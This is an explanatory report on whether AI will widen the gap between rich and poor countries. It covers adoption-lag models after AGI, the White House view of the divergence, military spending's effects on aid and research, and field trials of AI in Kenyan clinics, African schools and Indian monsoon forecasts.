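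*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) separates the time a technology takes to reach a country from how much people use it afterwards. Late arrival explains a significant part of the divergence in income between rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. In the twentieth, new technologies reached poor countries sooner, but the gap in how intensively people used them grew, which explains that century's divergence. An earlier version of the paper attributes 80% of the divergence since 1820 to these two patterns together.

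According to Coefficient Giving's account of the research, poor countries got the internet only about six years after rich ones. Smartphones, which are cheap and need little else to be useful, still took about 15 years to reach half of Sub-Saharan Africa. AI seems to be repeating the pattern, since chatbots have spread quickly but gaps in more complex uses remain wide.

### What a year of delay could cost

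Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, has estimated what such a lag would cost after AGI. Its model treats the economy as a long list of tasks, each done by a person or a machine. In the leading economies, machines take over all the tasks within 15 years, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Growth rises to 18% a year. Developing countries other than China, with 5.4 billion people, follow the same path ten years later.

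After 25 years, average income in those countries is about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag. The income lost over the whole period is worth about $1.2 quadrillion today, or about eleven years of current world output. Shortening the lag by one year would be worth $42.6 trillion. By the method Coefficient Giving uses to compare grants, that is as valuable as saving 115 million lives. These losses are relative to an imaginary world in which everyone adopts AI at once, so people in poor countries can still end up far richer than they are now.

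The lag in this model comes from the cost of machines compared with that of workers. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money for an employer in Seattle who pays a worker $65,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the robot has to become much cheaper before anyone buys it. Higher interest rates and unreliable electricity make the comparison even worse. The length of the lag is

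lag = years for the cost of machines to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

If machines are ten times less competitive with workers in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, they will become competitive in the poor country about ten years later, because a tenfold fall in cost takes about 3.3 halvings.

Under the same formula, an export rule or licence fee that made machines 30% more expensive in developing countries would add roughly 1.1 years to the lag, and one that doubled the cost would add about three years. By Coefficient Giving's figures, the 30% increase would cost on the order of $40 trillion if it applied to every developing country outside China.

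### How likely such growth is

These huge numbers depend on growth that no large economy has ever had. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most mainstream economists expect AI to add only tenths of a percentage point to annual growth. It also cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which AI experts who were asked to imagine rapid AI progress expected annual growth of about 5% in 2050.

If the leader grew at 5% a year for ten years while the follower stayed at 2%, an income ratio of 6 would rise to about 8, compared with about 6.2 in the IMF's high case with restricted access. The argument about speed therefore doesn't depend on 18% growth, though the figures in the trillions do.

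The 18% figure assumes that robots can do nearly all physical work, including cooking and construction. If AI automated only office work, poor countries could specialise in physical work, and Coefficient Giving concedes that its main point would then matter much less. Those are also the conditions under which wages converge in the ownership model.

Ruan's review of research on AI and growth, in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), explains that economists disagree about growth mostly because they make different assumptions about how many tasks AI can do and whether the remaining tasks limit growth. Work by Davidson that Ruan cites finds that automating AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions. AI has advanced fastest in software and mathematics, so it is much further along in automating research than in automating farms and building sites. Growth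 of 18% within 15 years is possible, but it is better treated as a scenario to prepare for than as a forecast.

### The White House view

White House economists have also asked whether AI will divide the world as industrialisation did. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) does not forecast a second divergence, but it clearly implies that the United States would come out ahead in one. It describes how the Trump administration is preparing for "American AI dominance", and the Council expects AI to raise output in the countries that embrace it.

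The paper collects estimates of AI's effect on output that range from about 1% to 45%, mostly over ten years. It does not analyze AGI, but it cites the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 estimate that growth could reach 45% a year if machines could do all human work. At that rate, the leader's output would grow about 41-fold during a ten-year lag.

The Council's evidence for an American lead is strongest on investment. Private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, although China also spends a lot of public money. The United States had about 74% of the world's AI computing power in May 2025, according to a dataset that covers only 10% to 20% of the total. The evidence that AI is already causing divergence is much weaker. The Council notes that members of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, have grown more than twice as fast as the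 G7, but members such as the United Arab Emirates may be growing quickly for reasons unrelated to AI.

A lead in investment shows who will own AI but not who will use it. According to research cited by the Council of Economic Advisers, middle-income countries accounted for half of global AI use in 2024 and low-income countries for less than 1%. Middle-income countries may therefore fall behind mainly in ownership, while the poorest fall behind in both ownership and use.

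The administration also wants to export American AI. If it succeeds, customers abroad will get AI sooner and pay American companies for it. A country such as Kenya could then shorten its lag and raise its output, while most of the rents went to California.

### What could shorten the lag

In Coefficient Giving's formula, cheaper machines would shorten the lag most. If their cost halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the lag would fall from ten years to five. Rivalry could help lower costs if both blocs competed to sell cheap equipment to third countries instead of trying to keep it from each other's partners.

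AI could also supply some of the expertise that poor countries lack. Coefficient Giving considers this a reason for hope but doubts that it would make up for expensive capital and low wages. It also doubts that strict regulation in rich countries would let poorer ones catch up, because the leading economies are competing too hard to hold AI back for long.

Developing countries have sometimes skipped a stage of technology, as when they adopted mobile phones without building landline networks. The Council of Economic Advisers suggests that they could use AI mainly through smartphones, with fewer data centres of their own. This would work well for advice, teaching and paperwork. But the gains from automating physical work, such as welding and harvesting, would still depend on machines.

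Trade could also help poor countries, because booming economies would need more minerals and energy, and their residents would have more money for holidays. Coefficient Giving expects poor countries to gain from such exports but thinks the opportunities will be narrow, because automated factories in rich countries would compete with poor countries' manufacturers.

The lag could also last more than ten years, or never end. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of Coefficient Giving's paper, objects that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, including electricity. The few that caught up began with low-wage exports and reinvested the earnings in machines. If AGI takes over that low-wage work, countries can no longer use it to pay for their own automation.

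Even a long lag would do limited harm if poor countries later grew faster than the leaders, as standard growth theory predicts for countries with little capital. Coefficient Giving regards this faster growth as the best outcome but doesn't count on it. Countries can catch up quickly by copying ideas, which cost little to share, but they catch up more slowly when the gains come from robots and data centres, because their owners expect to be paid.

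## How military competition changes what gets funded

Restricting access keeps some countries from using existing AI. A military race can also change what governments and researchers fund. It can draw public money away from civilian services, use up chips, electricity and skilled people, and steer research towards weapons. The loss of public money is the easiest of these effects to trace. Poorer countries have lost a great deal of funding through aid cuts since 2024, but rearmament explains only some of those cuts.

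### How the losses would reach poorer countries

A rich government that buys more drones must raise taxes, borrow, or spend less on something else. Foreign aid is tempting to cut because its recipients do not vote in the donor country. A poor government that fears a neighbour or an insurgency has the same choice but can borrow less, so it is more likely to take the money from its own clinics and schools.

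Armed forces and civilian users compete for the same chips, electricity and engineers. A chip in a military data centre cannot also run a hospital's model, and if armed forces buy enough of these resources, everyone else pays more for them. Buyers with the smallest budgets drop out first, including those in countries that have no part in the military competition.

The direction of research matters because poorer countries rely on tools that others develop. An engineer who trains a model to find tanks in satellite images could have trained it to find diseased maize instead. If nobody builds the maize model, farmers in Malawi go without a tool they never knew was possible, and the loss does not appear in any budget.

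### World military spending

Governments spent $2,887 billion on their armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026). After inflation, this was 2.9% more than in 2024 and the eleventh annual rise in a row.

| | Military spending in 2025 | Change since 2024 | Change since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $954 billion | −7.5% | +11% |
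| China (estimate) | $336 billion | +7.4% | +62% |
| Central and Western Europe | $580 billion | +16% | +81% |
| India | $92 billion | +8.9% | +39% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | $23 billion | +7.4% | +21% |
| World | $2,887 billion | +2.9% | +41% |

American spending fell mainly because Congress approved no new military aid for Ukraine, which SIPRI counts as part of the US total. The Pentagon has since asked for $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 42% more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

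These are record sums, but the world now spends 2.5% of its output on armed forces, compared with 5% to 8% during the Cold War, according to *The Security We Need* (2025), a report by the UN Secretary-General. Much of the recent increase has little to do with AI. Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove most of Europe's rearmament, and Nigeria raised its military budget by 55% in 2025 as insurgents gained ground.

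### How much of the money goes to AI

For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. This is about 240 times the $225.9 million the group received in 2026. Only $1 billion of the request is in the ordinary budget, and the rest depends on a separate spending bill. In April, Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) described the prospects for such bills as dim.

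Even the full request is a poor measure of AI spending, because it includes airframes and supply lines but leaves out AI in missile defence and intelligence. The Pentagon's acting comptroller said the wider package of more than $70 billion for drones and defences against them was "all going into existing systems and technologies", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). A year earlier, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems.

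China does not publish a military AI budget. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates from procurement records that the Chinese military spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. It probably spends far more now. Most European governments do not separate AI from other defence spending either. The European Defence Fund, the EU's main programme for joint defence research, spends about €1 billion a year on technology of every kind.

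Commercial spending is much larger. The Council of Economic Advisers puts private American AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion, which leaves out most of what the largest technology companies spend on their own data centres. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent roughly $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly for AI and cloud computing. The earlier $13.4 billion request is about 3% of that sum, and the $54.6 billion request is about 14%.

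Armed forces are unlikely to be the main reason chips and engineers are scarce. If a fifth of the $54.6 billion went to chips and data centres, that would be about $11 billion, or less than 3% of what the four companies invested. This could change with AGI. A government that believed AGI would decide a war could take over commercial data centres instead of buying its own, and nobody could predict that from current budgets.

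Companies build what customers will pay for, and people living on $3 a day can pay very little. AI tools for them, such as those a rural clinic might use, depend largely on public and charitable money, which is therefore a more relevant comparison for military spending than commercial AI investment. The funding request for autonomous warfare is almost a third of all the development aid that rich countries gave in 2025, and more than twice what they gave directly to Sub-Saharan Africa.

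### What a small share would buy

Low- and lower-middle-income countries are $97 billion a year short of what they need to reach their own 2030 education targets under the Sustainable Development Goals, according to the United Nations. That is about 3.4% of world military spending.

Poor countries could not close their education funding gap by disarming. Sub-Saharan Africa needs to find about $70 billion a year for education, which is three times the region's total military spending. Almost all of the money would have to come from countries with large military budgets, which would have to send it abroad instead of spending it at home. The money would also take years to improve learning, because school systems need that long to train good teachers.

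World military spending rose by $229 billion in 2024. A United Nations report suggests that this increase could close the education funding gap twice over and also cover the lower estimate of the gap in basic health care, $100 billion. That would cost $294 billion, but the increase would be enough to close each gap once.

The Sustainable Development Goals are underfunded by $4 trillion a year, and redirecting all of the world's military spending to them would still leave more than a quarter of that shortfall. The shortfall for climate adaptation is smaller. *Rebalancing Military Spending Towards Achieving Sustainable Development* (Tian and Liang, 2025) cites an estimate that 7% to 13% of military spending in 2024 would have covered it in developing countries.

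### Whether military spending crowds out health and education

Showing that money spent on the military would otherwise have funded something else is much harder than showing that it could have. The United Nations reports that in low- and middle-income countries, a 1% rise in military spending is associated with a 0.96% fall in public spending on health. In upper-middle-income countries, the fall is 0.56%. One of the studies behind these figures, by Fan, Liu and Coyte, covers countries around the world from 2000 to 2013. Research on education finds a similar pattern, but the UN report gives no comparable estimate.

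The estimated falls in health spending are too large to come only from money shifted to the military. Suppose a government spends $100 million on its army and $200 million on health, then raises the army's budget by 10%, or $10 million. If health spending falls 0.96% for every 1% rise in military spending, health would lose about $19 million, nearly twice what the army gained. A war or a recession probably cut tax revenue at the same time, and a war would also have raised military spending. The estimates are better evidence that the two budgets move in opposite directions in poorer countries than that higher military spending causes health spending to fall.

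In rich countries, it is uncertain whether military spending lowers or raises social spending. Lin, Ali and Lu (2015) found that health and education spending rose along with military spending in 29 OECD countries between 1988 and 2005, although the United Nations cites the study as evidence that military spending reduces social spending less in rich countries. Many European governments have raised military spending since 2022 without cutting social spending at home.

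Some rich countries have paid for higher military spending partly by borrowing. Germany changed its constitutional limit on debt in 2025 so that military spending above 1% of GDP no longer counts towards it. This lets Germany avoid cutting school budgets for now, but it must eventually repay the debt. If enough rich countries borrow heavily, interest rates may also rise for poorer governments, many of which already have large debts.

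A long war has shifted Russia's government spending toward the military. The military takes 20% of that spending, the highest share SIPRI has recorded for the country, and the civilian part of its social policy budget has shrunk steadily since 2022.

Military spending could also reduce civilian budgets later by slowing growth. Tian and Liang cite research in which EU countries' spending on health, education and social protection returned two to four times its cost in economic output. For military spending, the return is often less than the cost. These figures come from different studies with different methods, so the comparison is only rough.

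### Whether rearmament caused the aid cuts

Members of the OECD's aid committee, which includes most rich donors, gave $174.3 billion in 2025, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). That was 23.1% less than in 2024 after inflation, the largest annual fall on record. Direct aid to Sub-Saharan Africa fell by 26.3%. The OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near-term* (2026) forecasts another fall of 6.9% in 2026 and lists budget deficits, domestic priorities and pressure to spend more on defence among the causes.

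In February 2025, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that Britain would cut aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income by 2027 to pay for higher defence spending. Most of the effect is still to come. British aid fell by 10.8% in 2025, but military spending also fell, by 2.0%.

The United States accounts for about $39 billion of the fall of about $52 billion in global aid, or three-quarters. It cut aid by 56.9% in a year when its military spending also fell. The Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, because it considered much of the agency's work wasteful or contrary to American interests, rather than to pay for weapons. Even if every other donor had moved all the money it cut into defence, that would explain only a quarter of the global fall.

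Aid cuts paid for little of Europe's rearmament. Military spending in Central and Western Europe rose by about $80 billion in 2025, while EU members and Britain cut aid by $11–12 billion. Spain raised its military spending by 50% and its aid by 10.7%. In 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine, donors increased aid by 14% and military spending by 1.4%, according to SIPRI. But much of the extra aid went to Ukraine or to housing refugees in the donor countries, so it did little for Africa.

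Security concerns have also changed where aid goes. Counting money from EU institutions, Ukraine received $44.9 billion in 2025, while all the least developed countries together received $28.1 billion. This comparison overstates how much aid was diverted, because $20.4 billion of Ukraine's total came through a G7 loan scheme backed by income from frozen Russian assets and would not otherwise have gone to Africa.

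Whatever the cause, health aid is falling sharply. The OECD expects it to drop by 29% to 46% between 2024 and 2026, and aid for malaria control to drop by up to 59.6%. Malawi gets about 60% of its health funding from abroad, and its direct health aid from donor countries is due to fall by about half. If all of its foreign funding shrank at the same rate, its health system would lose around 30% of its money. A ministry facing cuts that large is unlikely to buy AI tools, even if they become very cheap.

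Some economists have argued that aid lets poor governments spend more of their own money on arms, in which case cutting aid might reduce military spending. SIPRI (2020) found that in low-income states, armed conflict explains much of why aid and military spending rise together, since countries at war need more of both.

### When military spending helps development

A country under attack struggles to run good schools. Multidimensional poverty, measured by shortfalls in health, education and living standards rather than by income, is three times as common in countries affected by conflict as elsewhere. The United Nations accepts that military spending can support growth where a serious threat exists, and that some fragile states have to restore basic safety before they can do anything else. Nigeria's larger military budget may be an example if it lets farmers return to their land.

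Most leading AI chips come from Taiwan, so a war there would interrupt the supply to clinics and ministries everywhere. If American and Taiwanese military spending prevents such a war, poorer countries benefit without paying for it.

Military spending is justified as deterrence only if it makes war less likely. If one side buys new drones and the other responds by buying as many, both have spent money and neither is safer. According to the United Nations, military budgets in East Asia tend to move together in this way. Nobody can observe the wars that deterrence prevented, so disagreements about whether the spending works are mostly about what the rival would do if one's own side spent less.

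The United Nations cites Afghanistan as a warning about military spending, but the rise in poverty there reflects the effects of losing the war more than those of funding an army. The United States spent $73 billion on military aid to Afghanistan between 2001 and 2020, and the share of Afghans in multidimensional poverty rose from 46.9% in 2015–16 to 52.2% in 2022–23. The Taliban took power in 2021, between those two measurements, and most foreign aid stopped.

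### Civilian benefits from defence research

Military research produced satellite navigation and the early internet, both now useful in the poorest countries. If AI follows the same path, military spending on it could eventually help civilians everywhere.

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen used data on industries in OECD countries and on French companies to measure how government research funding affects companies' own research spending. Governments may fund research in industries that are already doing well, which would make the funding look more effective than it is. The study therefore used changes in defence research, which depend mostly on wars and politics. The researchers found that a 10% increase in government-funded research leads companies in the same industry to spend about 4% to 6% more of their own money on research,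 and that companies in the same industry abroad also do more research.

Defence research has a small positive effect on productivity. Extra defence research worth 1% of an industry's output raises its annual productivity growth by roughly 0.05 percentage points, for example from 1% to 1.05%. At that rate, the yearly gain would take about 20 years to match the yearly cost. Public money for civilian research might do as well or better, so these results support funding research but don't show that it should be military.

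The evidence for spillovers across borders also comes from rich countries, whose companies can build on a foreign discovery. A country with few laboratories usually has to wait for a finished product. Satellite navigation reached such countries because the US government chose to share it, and until 2000 the American military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. Anyone with a cheap receiver can now use it without permission.

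Military AI is much less likely to spread so freely. Companies learn from defence research when engineers change jobs, publish papers and sell civilian versions, and secrecy limits all of these. Export controls can also keep the civilian versions, or the chips they need, from some of the countries that would benefit. The estimates by Moretti and colleagues come from past decades and many industries, so they probably overstate what poorer countries would gain from secret work on AI.

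In AI, technology now moves mostly from civilian to military use, a pattern the United Nations calls "spin-in". In its dispute with Anthropic, for example, the Pentagon wanted to use a commercial model for purposes the company had ruled out. Spin-in weakens the case for military research as a source of civilian progress. But it also means that armed forces divert less research from civilian work than one would expect from their budgets, because companies would have built the underlying models anyway. The diversion is probably worse in universities, where governments increasingly offer grants for work with military uses.

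### Proposals to redirect military spending

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, published *The Security We Need* in September 2025 at the request of member states. Its agenda begins with diplomacy and includes a yearly General Assembly debate until 2030 on military spending and progress towards the Sustainable Development Goals. Guterres also asks governments to discuss military budgets in disarmament talks, report them more openly, provide more development finance, and treat health and education as part of security. The agenda sets no target for cutting military spending and includes no means of enforcing one.

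Many governments welcomed the report at the General Assembly's disarmament committee that October, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The Assembly later passed a resolution on disarmament and development by 178 votes to 1, with one abstention, according to the group's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*. Such resolutions are not binding, and many countries that voted for this one are raising their military budgets.

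The UN has long tried to limit military spending. Article 26 of its 1945 Charter gives the Security Council the task of keeping peace while diverting as few resources as possible to arms. The Council's five permanent members now account for close to 60% of world military spending. During the Cold War, Western countries and the Soviet Union could not agree whether to verify each other's budgets before or after cutting them. In 1980 the General Assembly created a standard form for reporting military spending, but using it is voluntary.

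Ebo (2026), in *Rebalancing Security*, argues that the prospects for Article 26 "have never been bleaker". He also claims the share of resources going to arms has never been higher, but the UN's own figures show it was higher during the Cold War.

World military spending fell by almost 30% between 1991 and 1998. The United Nations attributes this mainly to governments' efforts to reduce their deficits, not to any agreement to pay for development. Aid also fell in most of those years. If tensions between the United States and China eased, governments might therefore save a lot of money without sending much of it to poorer countries, unless they had committed it in advance.

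The oldest commitment of this kind is the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden met it in 2025, and the donor average was 0.26%. If every donor had met it, aid would have been about $295 billion higher, an increase equal to roughly a tenth of world military spending.

Tian and Liang make a more modest proposal, that any government planning a large increase in military spending first publish an assessment of how much this would set back the Sustainable Development Goals. The assessment would include whether the money would come from funds meant for the goals. It would cost little and would give parliaments and aid groups something definite to argue about. It might not change many decisions, though, since Britain cut aid while openly saying that the money would go to defence.

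## What AI does for health, education and climate in poorer countries

A parliament deciding whether to move money away from civilian AI needs to know what civilian AI achieves. In field trials in poorer countries, AI tutors have raised test scores, and an AI assistant has improved clinicians' notes for a few cents per patient. It is much less certain that AI has made patients healthier or farmers richer, and the most impressive figures for those benefits are mostly projections.

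### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients see a clinical officer, who is not a doctor but has three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to check the officer's notes during the visit and show a green, yellow or red signal. Officers must acknowledge a red warning before they continue, but they make every decision themselves.

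Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had the AI tool. Independent doctors who read the visit notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors judged only what clinicians had written down, so some of the improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care. Nearly all the authors worked for Penda or OpenAI.

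A later trial measured patients' health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed results for 9,347 patients. Treatment failed within two weeks for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics; at one, officers with AI saw 329 of the 353 patients.

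A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible and could be worth having. The best estimate is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients. If that is right, each failure avoided cost about $8 in model fees, at $0.04 per patient. Officers with AI also spent about $0.15 less per patient on antibiotics, which more than covered the fee. Detecting a modest effect on deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

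The officers often ignored good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers fully followed the advice in only a fifth of these cases. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were justified in just 28% of them. A better model alone would not solve this problem.

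Some patients may have benefited greatly. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Nairobi clinical officer who credits the tool with helping her detect an infant's heart defect. Such cases are too rare to show up in a trial of this size.

Improvement was also hard to show at Penda because its care was already good. Some years earlier, simple reminders in its electronic records, along with other quality work, had raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. A rural public clinic that still follows guidelines 40% of the time has more to gain, but it may lack the electronic records that AI Consult needs. Simple reminders might also be a good first step for such a clinic.

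### Screening where specialists are scarce

The evidence is stronger for an older kind of AI that reads medical images. Low-income countries together have fewer than 1,000 radiologists, according to the World Bank's World Development Report 2026. In Bangladesh, clinics with AI screening for diabetic eye disease examined 39.5% more patients a day. In Rwanda, patients followed up referrals about 30% more often when AI graded their eye images than when they had to wait for a person to grade them.

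The cost of using AI to screen for tuberculosis depends heavily on what a clinic already has. An Indian government assessment in Maharashtra found that AI software read chest X-rays more accurately and more cheaply than radiologists. In Nigeria, adding AI-assisted X-rays to symptom checks at health camps found only eight more cases and raised costs significantly, because the camps needed portable machines and software licences.

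The World Bank cites a search of more than 280,000 papers that found only 17 studies measuring how AI tools for frontline health workers affected patients, quality of care or costs in low-resource settings.

### AI tutors in schools

The World Bank's best-known trial of an AI tutor took place in Benin City, Nigeria, in June and July 2024. De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, chose 657 pupils by lottery from 1,328 volunteers, typically aged 15, at nine public schools. Those chosen could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school, where they worked in pairs on English with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that then ran on GPT-4, while teachers supervised. The other pupils had no extra class.

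Winning a place raised English scores by 0.24 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Scores in the regular end-of-year English exam also rose, by 0.21. De Simone and colleagues equate the first gain with 1.5 years of ordinary schooling, which implies that pupils normally gain only about 0.16 standard deviations in a year. The comparison therefore reflects slow progress in the schools as much as the chatbot's effect.

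The trial cannot separate the effect of the chatbot from that of 18 extra hours of supervised study. In addition, 36% of the lottery winners and 50% of the others missed the final test. The gain remained after statistical corrections for these absences, but it depends heavily on one large school. Without that school, the gain on the whole test, which also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, falls from 0.31 to 0.16. The researchers' estimate that the benefits are worth 161 to 260 times the cost is a projection that uses Kenyan wage data and assumes six weeks of tutoring will raise pupils' pay for 40 years.

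A trial in Sierra Leone tested AI in maths lessons without adding study time. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in 48 classes at 12 schools. For eight weeks in late 2025, half of the classes used Google's Gemini in about half of their normal maths lessons. Teachers in both groups had the same training, and an outside organisation wrote the tests. The AI classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the other classes (margin of error 0.03 to 0.49). Google was testing its own product, and some of the gain may have come from the excitement of using it, which every group of teachers mentioned.

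Other trials found smaller gains or none. *One Click Away* reports small gains from a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee schools, where pupils used an AI tutor, Khanmigo, in remedial maths. In Türkiye, pupils who had practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse once they lost access to it than pupils who had never had it. Many had used it to get answers without doing the work. A version designed to prevent this reduced the harm.

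| Trial | What pupils did | Comparison group | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria (De Simone and colleagues) | English with a chatbot after school | No extra class | +0.24 |
| Sierra Leone (Google and Fab AI) | Maths with Gemini in half of lessons | Usual lessons | +0.26 |
| Ghana (cited by De Simone and colleagues) | Maths tutor on a phone, one hour a week | No access to the tutor | +0.36 |
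| Tennessee (*One Click Away*) | Khanmigo in remedial maths | Not assigned to Khanmigo | +0.06 to +0.08 a year |
| Türkiye, ordinary chatbot (cited by the World Bank) | Maths practice, then an exam without AI | No AI | −0.09 |
| Türkiye, chatbot with safeguards (cited by the World Bank) | Maths practice, then an exam without AI | No AI | −0.05 |

The World Bank reports an average gain of 0.12 from AI tutoring across six studies in five countries, including some of these. The median for all kinds of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries is 0.10. This suggests that AI tutoring is a decent education programme, though its average gain may fall as larger studies replace small pilots.

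Weaker pupils gained less in both African trials where researchers checked for a difference. In Sierra Leone, the gain shrank by about 0.2 for every standard deviation a pupil started below the average, so a pupil who started one standard deviation below gained only about 0.06.

Teachers also matter when pupils learn with AI tutors. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials of a reading tutor in which nearly half of the children left to use it alone never used it, despite having dedicated time for it. In Sierra Leone, where teachers planned and led the lessons, 69% of pupils completed the 12 hours Google had asked for.

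### Forecasts and advice for farmers

Indian farmers have to decide what to plant before they know when the monsoon will arrive. If they sow too early and the rain stops, the crop can fail. In 2025 the Ministry of Agriculture sent 38 million farmers text messages with AI-based forecasts of when the rains would start in their area. The forecasts combined two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and the European weather centre's AIFS, with more than a century of rainfall records.

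Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, compared AI weather models with a simple alternative, the average start date of the rains in past years. For forecasts up to 15 days ahead in central India, most models' errors were about two days smaller than those of the average date. Between 16 and 30 days ahead, most models did no better than the average date, although a few remained useful for about three weeks. The 2025 season was a good test because the rains came early in the south and then stalled for almost three weeks. Both of the chosen models predicted the pause.

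The figure of 38 million includes every farmer who was sent a message, whether or not they earned more because of it. Between 31% and 52% of farmers changed their planting decisions, according to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid Kharif sowing*, but there was no comparison group to show what they would have done otherwise. The economist Michael Kremer, who helps lead the university team behind the forecasts, projects that farmers will gain more than $100 for each dollar the government spends.

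J-PAL's *The Impact of Long-Range Weather Forecasts for Farmers’ in India* summarises a randomised trial of how farmers use forecasts, run in 250 villages in the Indian state of Telangana. Households in 100 villages received a forecast about 40 days before the rains, those in another 100 received nothing, and those in the remaining 50 received insurance. Farmers who learned that the rains would come later than they had expected planted 22% less land, while those who learned that the rains would come earlier planted 21% more. Food consumption per person rose by 7%. Floods made the effect on profits hard to measure.

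An article on EPIC India's website calls the Telangana forecasts AI-based, but J-PAL credits them to a German climate institute and does not mention AI. The trial also covered only one year, when the forecast was extremely accurate. In tests on the past fifty years, it was right about 73% of the time. The trial shows that a good forecast helps farmers, and Masiwal and colleagues show that AI can produce good forecasts, at least two weeks ahead. No trial of the Indian programme has yet measured both the accuracy of its AI forecasts and their benefit to farmers.

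Studies of AI farming advice also leave the effect of the AI itself unclear. In Nigeria, one government adviser may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers, so there is a large need for advice by phone. A randomised trial of a phone service in the Indian state of Odisha found better harvests and fewer severe crop losses, with benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost. But the service started in 2018 and added AI later, so the result does not show how much AI contributed. Farmers using an AI adviser in seven African countries reportedly had yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbouring farms, but they chose to use it and may have been better farmers already.

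### Emissions from AI and emissions it could avoid

Weather forecasts help people cope with climate change but do not slow it. AI could also reduce emissions, for example by helping power grids waste less electricity. However, the World Bank projects that data centres' electricity use will double by 2030.

If data centres used 3% of a country's electricity, AI would have to cut everyone else's use by about 3.1% to offset them. Only savings that would not have happened without AI count, and people who save electricity may spend the money on something else that causes emissions. The electricity AI uses is easier to measure than the emissions it avoids, because electricity companies can meter a data centre, while estimates of avoided emissions depend on assumptions about how widely people will use AI and what they would have done without it. None of the trials described here measured emissions.

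Cutting civilian programmes in poor countries would barely reduce AI's emissions. The AI weather model AIFS uses about a thousandth of the energy that conventional methods use per forecast, according to *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change* from the University of Chicago Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth.

### Which uses need the best models

Most of these programmes use models far behind today's best. The trials in Kenya and Nigeria used GPT-4o and GPT-4, which current open-weight models can match. Penda cared more about speed than the most advanced reasoning, because clinicians need advice before the patient leaves the room. Many AI weather models are free to download, and the University of Chicago team says they can run on desktop computers, although training them takes far more computing power. The Sierra Leone trial used Google's top models,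 but it did not test whether a cheaper one would have done as well.

Diagnosis is the most likely exception. In a Nigerian study cited by the World Bank, a language model did not reliably identify diagnoses that health workers had missed, and the workers could not tell its good advice from its bad advice. A stronger model might do better, but it would still depend on what the health worker wrote down and need information on which diseases were common locally at that time of year.

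Restrictions on frontier models would therefore do these programmes little harm, as long as older models stayed available. A sudden cut-off would be worse, because the chatbots run on American companies' servers. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could switch to another model, but a school with no technical staff that relies on a free chatbot would find switching much harder.

### What holds back expansion

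Penda would pay about $15,000 a year to run AI Consult for 1,000 visits a day, at $0.04 a patient. Staff, equipment and electricity cost much more. The Edo tutoring programme cost about $48 per pupil for six weeks even though the chatbot was free, and the researchers estimate $124 for a full school year. A state offering it to 100,000 pupils would need $12.4 million a year, or less if it spread the fixed costs. It would also need computers, since the researchers chose only schools with computer labs. Even those schools often had power cuts and internet failures.

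AI works poorly in many local languages, and money for equipment can't solve that. In a World Bank survey, more than three-quarters of the low- and lower-middle-income governments that responded called this an important barrier. Officials also named a lack of skills and poor connectivity. The World Bank warns that AI companies are selling below cost to win customers, so model fees could rise and become a bigger obstacle.

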